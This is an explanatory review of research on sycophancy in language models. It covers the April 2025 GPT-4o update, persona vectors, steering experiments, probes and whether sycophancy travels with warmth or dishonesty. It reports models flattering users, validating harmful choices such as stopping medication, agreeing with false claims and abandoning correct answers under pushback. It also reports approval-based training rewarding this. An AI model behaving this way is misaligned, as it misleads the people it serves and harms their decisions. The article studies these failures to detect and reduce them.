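# Sycophancy and other character traits in language models: do they shift together?

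## What it means for sycophancy to be part of a character

Sycophancy in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Companies train these models to give replies that people like, and because people often like agreement and praise, the training can produce too much of both. It is less clear whether sycophancy is a separate habit or part of a wider character. If it is part of a character, making a model less sycophantic may also make it colder, and training it to flatter may also make it careless with facts or give it worse faults.

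The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and on 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) reports more serious replies. One user said ChatGPT had congratulated them on stopping their medication, and screenshots showed it praising another user's anger at someone who had asked for directions.

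More than one habit may have changed in the new version of GPT‑4o. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes an attempt to improve the model's "default personality", a broad target. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions alongside flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had noticed before the release that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going.

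These items could be several changes, or they could all be one habit of telling users what they want to hear. An angry user wants to hear that the anger is justified, and an impulsive one wants to hear "go ahead". To decide between these readings, it would help to know whether the updated model also made more mistakes on plain factual questions where the user had no stake in the answer. OpenAI wrote that its standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding and chat, had generally looked good, which counts a little against a general decline. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and neither account includes scores for other traits before and after the update.

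In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) records complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten its earlier rapport with users, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Warmth and sycophancy seem to have decreased together. But this episode is as hard to interpret as the previous one, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and the evidence that it was colder comes from users' impressions, not measurements.

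### Behaviour, trait, character and persona

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (such as a belief, a wish or a flattering self-image), the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or independence. By this definition, a model is not sycophantic merely for being polite or kind, or for agreeing with a user who is right.

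Sycophancy can take several forms. A model that agrees with a user who insists water is a chemical element shows sycophantic agreement, as does one that drops a correct answer because the user objected. The cereal cafe reply is empty praise. In Gerken's example of validating bad conduct, a user described steering a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into several animals, and the model praised them for prioritizing what mattered most to them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how models handle personal advice, groups such cases as "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's self-image. Whether all these forms share a cause is an open question.

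Each of these replies is a behaviour, something a model does on one occasion. A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many topics and situations, so flattery about poems, business plans and medical decisions is much better evidence of a trait than flattery about one poem. Researchers often split a trait into parts before they test for it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, divides deference into taking instructions literally, avoiding challenges to the user and holding back suggestions. Researchers usually measure a trait with a trait score, for which a second model, the judge, rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a response shows the trait.

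A character is a set of traits that a model shows together and that shift together. A model can be both warm and sycophantic, but the two traits don't form a character if its developer can change either without changing the other. A persona is the character a model displays in a given conversation. The default persona is the helpful assistant, but a user who asks for a harsh critic gets a different one from the same model.

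### Training and activations

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In preference optimization, the developer supplies pairs of responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated ones more likely.

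Training can make a model sycophantic when it treats someone's approval as a measure of quality. *ELEPHANT* reports that existing preference datasets implicitly reward sycophancy. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole reply, including its tone, length and verdict, so this kind of reward can change several traits at once even if nothing inside the model connects them.

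Researchers look inside a model by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads or writes text. In the 40-layer model that Yap studied, each layer produces 2,048 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, these 2,048 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which also has directions and angles between them. A persona vector is a direction in this space, computed as the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. Steering means adding the vector to the activations, or subtracting it, to change the model's behaviour.

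The standard measure of how far two vectors *a* and *b* point the same way is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

### Three senses of "moving together"

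The claim that two traits move together may mean that their directions are similar, that their scores are correlated, or that changing one changes the other, and each of these needs its own evidence.

To test whether traits have similar directions, a researcher needs a vector for each trait from the same layer of the same model, and then computes the cosine between them. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did this for human personality traits and found that some pairs overlap, including agreeableness and openness. It also found that removing all the overlap between traits made steering markedly less effective.

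Testing whether two traits are correlated requires scoring both across many models, prompts or training runs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, offers a small example, comparing three later ChatGPT models with GPT-4o on many traits. The chat version of GPT-5 is the most verbose of the three, followed by GPT-5.3 and then GPT-5.1. The models rank in the same order on politeness and active engagement with the user. However, longer replies have more room for courtesies, and with only three models, a second trait would match the order of the first one time in six by chance. The scores also fit poorly with the complaints about GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on politeness and considerably higher on engagement.

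To show that a change in one trait causes a change in another, a researcher has to alter the first, by steering or training, and measure the second. The experiment should also include a control, such as a random vector of the same size or the same amount of training on neutral text. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards "nervous" and found that "careless" also rose, by 18% as much as "nervous" did. In this case, the vectors for the two traits were modestly similar and the side effect was also modest.

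Two traits' scores can be correlated across models even when the traits aren't linked within any one model. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a chatbot and gives users' thumbs-up more weight in some than in others. Users reward both flattery and playfulness, so versions that score higher on one also score higher on the other. Within each version, though, the vectors for the two traits might be at right angles, and steering to remove playfulness might leave flattery unchanged.

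Now suppose that steering the same chatbot towards haste makes it skip checking users' claims, so it agrees with more errors. Haste then causes sycophancy, even if the vectors for the two traits are at right angles. If the company happens to train its hastier versions harder against flattery, haste and sycophancy scores may not correlate across versions. Two traits can also have similar vectors when neither trait affects the other and their scores don't correlate, if the later layers never use what the vectors share.

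Evidence from real models gives some support to these separations. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate. Each had a cosine similarity of at most 0.17 in absolute value with a vector built specifically for sycophancy. Yet on average the role vectors achieved 68% of that vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. They caution that separate directions may still act through the same mechanisms downstream.

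Yap found something like that shared machinery. Vectors for five supposedly different traits all mainly affected whether the model acted independently or deferred to the user. Two of the vectors, for eagerness to use tools and for risk-taking, were almost orthogonal (cosine −0.017) and predicted their traits about equally well. Only the tool-use vector redirected the model's behavior, which suggests that a direction can predict a trait without giving control over it.

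### What can make traits look linked when they are not

Steering a model hard enough breaks it, and a broken model may agree less simply because it does less of everything. Under Yap's risk-taking vector, the model asked the user for help less often, which alone could look like a drop in deference. But it didn't act on its own more often, and it made no tool calls at all in 70% of the test scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Kelkar and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on Qwen, where random vectors also reduced sycophancy on average. The three critical roles exceeded that average reduction by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. Some of the 98% may therefore come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction.

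Training can do similar damage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a good set of checks for it. Models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, but they did almost as well on two standard benchmarks and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers also trained some models to be colder, and those kept or improved their performance. The cold models are the most informative control because they show that changing a model's manner does not by itself make it less reliable.

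Warm tone is a harder confound, since a sycophantic reply is usually also a kind one. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a model write 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. The replies in each pair shared the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts warranted and the other simply endorsed the user. *ELEPHANT*'s score for emotional validation flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the endorsements. Its separate score for accepting the user's framing flagged 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the endorsements, but it flagged most sound replies too once the style of delivery varied. Anyone who used the validation score to measure sycophancy would find sycophancy tied to warmth because of how the score works.

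Instructions can also make sycophancy and warmth fall together. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight and failures to acknowledge the user's feelings rose in all eight, significantly in five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while the share with a cold or dismissive failure rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A different prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% with no rise in coldness, and three other models responded the same way. The two traits may still be partly linked, because the researchers tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules and it never reduced sycophancy as much as the accuracy-first prompt did.

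Judge models, like human raters, can let one overall impression influence every separate score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in essay grading as the correlation among a judge's sub-scores beyond what real differences between essays explain. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders, but the human graders showed plenty of it themselves. The effect may be larger or smaller when judges score traits in chatbot replies. Still, a researcher who asks one judge to rate a reply for sycophancy, warmth and honesty in a single call should expect the three scores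 to correlate somewhat even if the traits are unrelated.

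## How a sycophancy direction is found and checked

To compare traits inside a model, researchers first find a direction for each trait. The usual method, which dates from 2025, involves no training. The model answers the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions to be honest, and researchers compare its activations in the two cases.

### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts with a plain-language description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sycophantic model as one that emphasizes praise and agreement and adapts its views to the user's, "even at the cost of factual accuracy". This description treats flattery and false agreement as one trait before anyone has examined a model's internals.

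A strong language model then turns the description into test materials. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the original method uses five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric for the judge. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's first message. One sycophantic prompt in Izawa and colleagues' set includes "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear", while the opposing prompt begins "Prioritize accuracy and honesty in your responses".

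The researcher uses twenty of the forty questions to build the vector and keeps the other twenty to test it. The model answers each question in the building set ten times under each of the ten prompts, giving 2,000 responses, 1,000 on each side. Because the questions are the same on both sides, differences in topic should cancel out.

Some responses don't match their instructions. For example, a model trained to be honest may correct the user even when the system prompt tells it to agree, and including that reply would dilute the sycophantic examples. Some studies therefore use a judge model to rate how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps responses to trait-inducing prompts if they score above 50 and responses to opposed prompts if they score below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also discards responses that score under 50 for coherence.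 The risk-taking study used the same twelve questions for every trait, took one answer per prompt and kept every answer. This takes less computation but leaves in any reply that didn't follow its instructions.

For each remaining response, the researcher records the activations at one layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, and averages them. A response of any length thus becomes a single list of numbers, *h*. These numbers usually come from the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the network adds its output. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

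*v* = (1/|*T*|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ *h*(*x*)

The first sum runs over the set *T* of responses that show the trait and the second over the set *N* of responses that don't. Once the researcher has *v*, the projection of any new response is

*p* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

and steering replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. A negative α steers away from the trait.

Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, and they averaged (6, 3) on sycophantic responses and (3, −1) on honest ones. The difference is *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5. The sycophantic average has a projection of (18 + 12)/5 = 6, and the honest average has a projection of (9 − 4)/5 = 1. A new response at (4, 2) has a projection of (12 + 8)/5 = 4, slightly closer to the sycophantic average. Steering with α = 0.5 adds 0.5*v*, which moves the response to (5.5, 4) and raises its projection to 6.5.

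Researchers care about the cosine similarity between trait vectors because it determines how much steering along one changes the projection onto the other. Suppose the same model has a vector *w* = (5, 0) for warmth. Its cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0)/(5 × 5) = 0.6. The steering that raised the sycophancy projection by 2.5 therefore raises the warmth projection by 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, from 4 to 5.5. If *w* were (4, −3) instead, the cosine would be 0 and the warmth projection wouldn't change.

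Steering strengths from different studies aren't comparable unless the vectors have the same scale. Kelkar and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and then needed strengths of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations.

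### Paired answers instead of opposed prompts

An older method, contrastive activation addition, needs no acting. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. They fed each question to the model twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter, and read the activations at that letter. The vector is the average difference over all the pairs in the dataset *D*:

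*v* = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*₊) − *a*(*p*, *c*₋)]

Here *p* is the question, *c*₊ and *c*₋ are the two answer letters, and *a* gives the activations at the chosen layer.

The two texts in a pair differ by one token, so they can't differ in length, style or politeness, as responses to opposed system prompts can. However, the pairs cover a narrower idea of sycophancy. Their questions came from existing sets about politics and language research, where being sycophantic means choosing the answer that fits the user's views. They don't cover flattery, such as praising a bad poem.

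The vector nevertheless affected free text. When a user told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert, the model called this a great idea with the vector added at layer 13 and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted. GPT-4 rated open-ended answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 0.58 to 1.26 when Panickssery and colleagues added the vector and fell to 0.26 when they subtracted it.

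The paper's multiple-choice results for the larger 13B model are much weaker. Without steering, the model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it, which should have raised the probability, also lowered it, to 0.60. The paper's claim that the method steers every behaviour it tested therefore doesn't hold for sycophancy in this model, although the test had only 50 questions.

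Kelkar and colleagues later had more success with vectors of the same kind, built from about 2,000 pairs. Subtracting them lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points on Gemma (from 59.7%) and by 20.9 points on Qwen (from 84%). On Qwen, random vectors of the same size lowered it by 5.3 points on average. The team didn't compare these vectors with ones from opposed prompts, so it is unclear how similar the two methods' directions are.

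### How the judge's ratings become a trait score

Filtering and testing both depend on the judge. The simplest way to use one is to ask for a number and take whatever it writes. But before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and those probabilities contain more information than the one it picks. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, define the trait score as the average of all ratings from 0 to 100, weighted by probability:

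trait score = Σ *s* *p*ₛ / Σ *p*ₛ

where *p*ₛ is the probability that the judge gives to the rating *s*. If a judge gives 80 a probability of 0.5, 90 a probability of 0.3 and 60 a probability of 0.1, and spends the remaining 0.1 on words, the score is (40 + 27 + 6)/0.9, or about 81. Su and colleagues drop a response when the ratings together receive a probability below 0.25, since the judge is then mostly trying to write something other than a number.

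The weighting makes the score finer, but the rubric can still measure the wrong thing. One researcher applied a general sycophancy rubric to short answers to science questions where the user had stated a wrong belief. The rubric scored flattery and validation, and replies got scores near zero even when the model agreed with the error. Detecting that agreement required a second rubric, which measured how far the reply deferred to the user's belief.

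### Steering as a test of the direction

A vector built this way differs between sycophantic and honest responses by construction. Steering tests whether it can also make a model sycophantic. The same researcher took a persona vector for sycophancy from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, and added it at strengths from −6 to +6 while the model answered 20 questions that had not been used to build the vector. At +2, the judge's average sycophancy score rose from 4 to 90, with coherence still at 86. Beyond a strength of about 3 in either direction, the text lost coherence and the sycophancy scores meant little.

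Random damage is unlikely to explain a jump from 4 to 90, because a damaged model doesn't usually produce fluent agreement. The check is less informative about removing sycophancy, because the starting score of 4 left almost none to remove. The vector can also control sycophancy without reliably measuring it. When the researcher later trained the model to lower a judge's sycophancy score, the score fell but the projection onto the vector rose.

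Common benchmarks don't reliably show when steering is too strong. Izawa and colleagues steered the same Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six persona vectors and tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores changed by no more than 0.5% under every vector except the one for hallucination (inventing facts), even at strengths where the models' free text had become incoherent. The text also became incoherent at lower strengths when they added a trait than when they suppressed one. A study that reports steady benchmark scores under strong steering may therefore be measuring sycophancy in incoherent text.

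Subtracting averages to find a direction works better on some models than on others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at strengths that keep coherence at 80 and averages the results over several traits. Plain mean-difference vectors reached a trait expression of 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 46.1 on Llama-3.2-3B. Other fixed vectors reached 89.0 and 79.3 on the two Llama models, so subtracting averages doesn't always find the most effective direction. A weak steering result on Llama may therefore be due more to the method than to the trait.

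### Where persona control sits in the network

Each layer of these models has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of units called heads, which work in parallel to carry information between positions in the text, for example from the system prompt to the word the model is about to write. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream.

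Izawa and colleagues computed persona vectors at the inputs and outputs of all these parts for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and "loser" (a defeatist manner). In the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, each trait's direction in the residual stream changed gradually. It then turned sharply after the attention part of layer 20 (the layer used in the steering check above) and stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the turn came at layer 14. Steering the output of these attention parts raised trait scores substantially, while steering other parts had little effect. Hallucination in Qwen was a partial exception, since steering had its strongest effect at layer 19.

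The team then measured how much each head contributed to the persona vector in the decisive layer. The same three heads contributed most for all six traits: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering any one of them raised trait scores, though the head with the largest effect varied by trait.

They also ran the experiment in reverse on Qwen. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to show a trait while setting the output of the high-contribution heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect.

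Sycophancy therefore depends on the same attention heads as malice and invented facts, at least in these two models. The traits may still have different directions, because one head can output a sycophancy vector in one context and a malice vector at right angles to it in another. Humour and passion also depend on these heads, so the overlap isn't evidence of a special link between sycophancy and worse faults. If training altered these heads indiscriminately, humour would probably change along with sycophancy.

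Another reading is that the heads may carry instructions about how to behave, whatever the behaviour is. All six vectors came from models acting on a system prompt, and attention heads move information from the prompt to the reply. A model that flatters because of its training, without being prompted to, might depend on these heads much less. The experiments don't show which reading is right, because the heads were switched off only when the model was prompted to show the trait.

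The localization is also weaker in other models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Gemma's persona vectors changed direction sharply more than once. The researchers suggest that larger models may spread the function more widely.

### What a direction does not establish

A successful steering test shows that a vector can control sycophancy, but other vectors may work about as well, as Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors did. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such alternatives must exist. Adding a vector *v* with a small strength α changes the model's output by roughly α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the later layers respond to a change in activations. If some vector *v*₀ has no effect on the output (*Jv*₀ = 0), then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer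 identically. In the two-number model above, if later layers used only the first number, (3, 4) and (3, −10) would have the same effect, even though their cosine is −0.59.

The mathematics is sound, but the experiments support it less well than Venkatesh and Kurapath claim. They added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, including agreeableness and truthfulness, and automatic classifiers found negligible differences in the resulting text. But the added vectors clearly had an effect that the classifiers didn't detect, because the model's raw scores for the next token changed a lot. For agreeableness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering shifted these scores by a distance of 76, and adding a right-angled vector of equal size shifted them by another 65.

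Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors, including one for sycophancy, at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the training and had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model towards their traits, though later vectors generally worked better. Two vectors for the same trait can therefore have a cosine of about 0.3, so a similar cosine between vectors for two differently named traits doesn't prove that the traits are distinct.

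The procedure also doesn't separate sycophancy from tone. Two of the five sycophantic prompts in Izawa and colleagues' set ask for praise or flattery, and their opposites ask for balance or respectful disagreement. The subtraction keeps whatever differs between the two sides, so the vector probably contains some warmth and enthusiasm along with false agreement. When this vector resembles one for warmth, part of the resemblance may come from the prompts. Replies matched for tone, like the pairs Pulipaka and colleagues wrote to test scoring methods, would isolate sycophancy better.

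Steering can also change a model's tone without changing which answer it picks. Kelkar and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt from a user who presented John Locke's view of knowledge as their own. The unsteered model flattered the user and took their side, while the model under the skeptic vector wrote "I must respectfully disagree". Both versions picked the same answer when asked to choose between two. Similarly, the judge vector on Qwen weakened the model's preference for sycophantic answers nearly as much as the skeptic vector did, but it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for the skeptic vector.

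A vector is meaningful only in the model it came from or a closely related one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vectors worked across training stages of one model, and Panickssery and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 with vectors from the version before chat training. Unrelated models may have different numbers of activations, and even when the numbers match, the hundredth activation in one has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other. When activations don't correspond, researchers have to learn a translation between the two models before they can move a vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this from a smaller to a larger model of the same family. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors moved with the best translation scored 5.6 points lower on average than vectors built in the target model.

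Giving two vectors the same name doesn't replace such a translation. Kelkar and colleagues also tested vectors for the roles of scientist and contrarian, and both reduced sycophancy in both models, but only when they steered Gemma towards the role and Qwen away from it.

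## Is sycophancy one trait or several?

The usual persona vector for sycophancy comes from prompts that ask for both praise and agreement, so it can't show whether they are one trait or two. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate vector for each and tests whether changing one behavior changes the other.

### Separating agreement from praise

The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, such as which country a city is in. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance couldn't explain a wrong answer later. In each test, the user then claimed an answer, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers classed the model's agreement as sycophantic if it repeated a false claim and genuine if it repeated a true one. For sycophantic praise, they added phrases such as "You are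 brilliant" to replies, whether or not the claim was right.

In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise vector's similarity to either stayed below 0.2 in all layers. The early layers seem to represent only that a reply agrees with the user, while the middle layers also distinguish agreement with a truth from agreement with an error.

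Steering also changed mainly the targeted behaviour. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the most affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The praise vector changed praise by 9.3 points and the most affected other behaviour by 0.4. Praise was less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

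These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem for a split between the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single tendency to agree with users controlled both, strengthening it would increase agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Weakening it would mostly reduce agreement with true claims, because the model accepted so few false ones to begin with. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so a single tendency would have produced much the same pattern.

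Their test on questions about popular misconceptions is more convincing. Without steering, 49.8% of replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim, so steering could raise or lower either rate. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else, and the vector for genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. In longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The vectors differed much less in their effect on how often the model reversed its position: the sycophantic agreement vector added 0.14 reversals per conversation and the genuine agreement vector added 0.10.

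Steering towards praise could have raised false agreement but mostly didn't, so praise doesn't have the dial problem. This shows that a model can flatter without agreeing. It doesn't show how often the two occur together in ordinary conversation, because the researchers varied praise and correctness independently when they built their data. Neither of their outside benchmarks tests praise directly.

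Earlier vectors could steer "sycophancy" as a whole even if its forms are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that an average difference taken over a mixture of behaviours overlaps with all of them, so adding it can shift several at once.

### Is caving a kind of lying?

In these experiments, sycophantic agreement appeared in false replies and genuine agreement in true ones. The vector that separates them might therefore represent falsehood in general, which would make sycophantic agreement a form of dishonesty.

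Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, examined models that drop a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?" They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a behaviour from activations, on different parts of two small models. A probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream detected this behaviour with 99.6% accuracy, yet steering the residual stream didn't reduce it. Steering a small set of attention heads reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% on Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% on Llama 3.2 3B. Adding random vectors to the attention heads also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy.

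They then compared their sycophancy direction in Gemma with an established direction for truthfulness. About a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both, and the average cosine between the directions was −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but, unlike steering against sycophancy, didn't stop it abandoning correct ones.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a sharper split in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in five areas: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one area worked well in the other four. But on answers that the model had switched to match a user who claimed expertise, the probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random positive example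 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did detect sycophantic answers. The model therefore has a signal common to all these kinds of falsehood, including sycophancy, but probes trained on plain facts don't detect it.

Chat training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on facts reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had only been pre-trained, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

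Ying and colleagues also give a reason to distrust low cosines. An ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including the thousands in which a model's activations hardly vary. They weight the dimensions by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the activations have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two vary independently, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some pairs of traits with a low ordinary cosine may therefore overlap in the dimensions where activations vary most.

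*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for a much closer link between sycophancy and lying. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each of twelve open models twice, first by how much their output changed when a user's claim was wrong instead of right, then by how much it changed when a bare statement was false instead of true. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

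The two studies more likely got different results because they measured different things than because trained probes pick up details specific to one task, which is Pandey's explanation for the earlier failures. The successful transfers in Pandey's paper, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, also come from trained probes. Pandey's sycophancy vector contrasts prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, before the model has replied. It captures the detection of an error, which ought to resemble the detection of any false statement. Ying and colleagues compared answers in which the model gave in with answers in which it held firm. A model could detect a user's mistake with the heads that respond to other falsehoods and still give in through a different mechanism. The silencing experiment fits this reading, because if the model depended on those heads to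 judge facts, its accuracy should have fallen too.

When a user states a contested opinion, there is no factual error for the model to detect. Pandey found that agreeing with such opinions involves many of the same attention heads as agreeing with factual errors, but the two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. So agreeing with a user's politics and accepting a user's wrong arithmetic seem to work differently inside the model, though many tests count both as sycophancy.

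### Evidence for a common scale

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, found sycophancy to be more unified. They had a model rewrite a neutral reply in three increasingly sycophantic steps, then in three steps in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels. They analysed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 65,536 features, they kept those whose average activity rose steadily towards either end of the scale.

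A classifier using only these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. The researchers also checked seven attributes, ranging from overt flattery to failure to correct false assumptions, and the features' combined activity correlated with five of them. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.75, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for an equal number of random features. Setting selected features to zero brought the average score on *ELEPHANT*'s measures of social sycophancy to 0.33, compared with 0.43 with a persona vector. However, the test had only 50 scenarios and the scores varied widely.

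The rewriting may have created much of this unity. A model told to be more sycophantic will probably add flattery, eagerness and agreement together, because they all fit the instruction. Even so, the attributes didn't all rise together. Flattery rose steeply and then levelled off, while politeness peaked at the neutral level.

### How each form changes during training

Developers don't normally ask for sycophancy, so a model's ordinary training shows whether different forms of sycophancy rise together when no one asks for them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at every major stage of training.

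The caving test used mathematical and medical questions. After the model answered correctly, it received rebuttals that ranged from a bare contradiction to an invented citation. The caving score is the share of rebuttals that led to a wrong answer. For opinion mirroring, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions. A neutral model would side with the user half the time. The social score averages four rates from *ELEPHANT*: two for emotional validation, one for avoiding direct guidance and one for accepting the user's framing. All scores are percentages.

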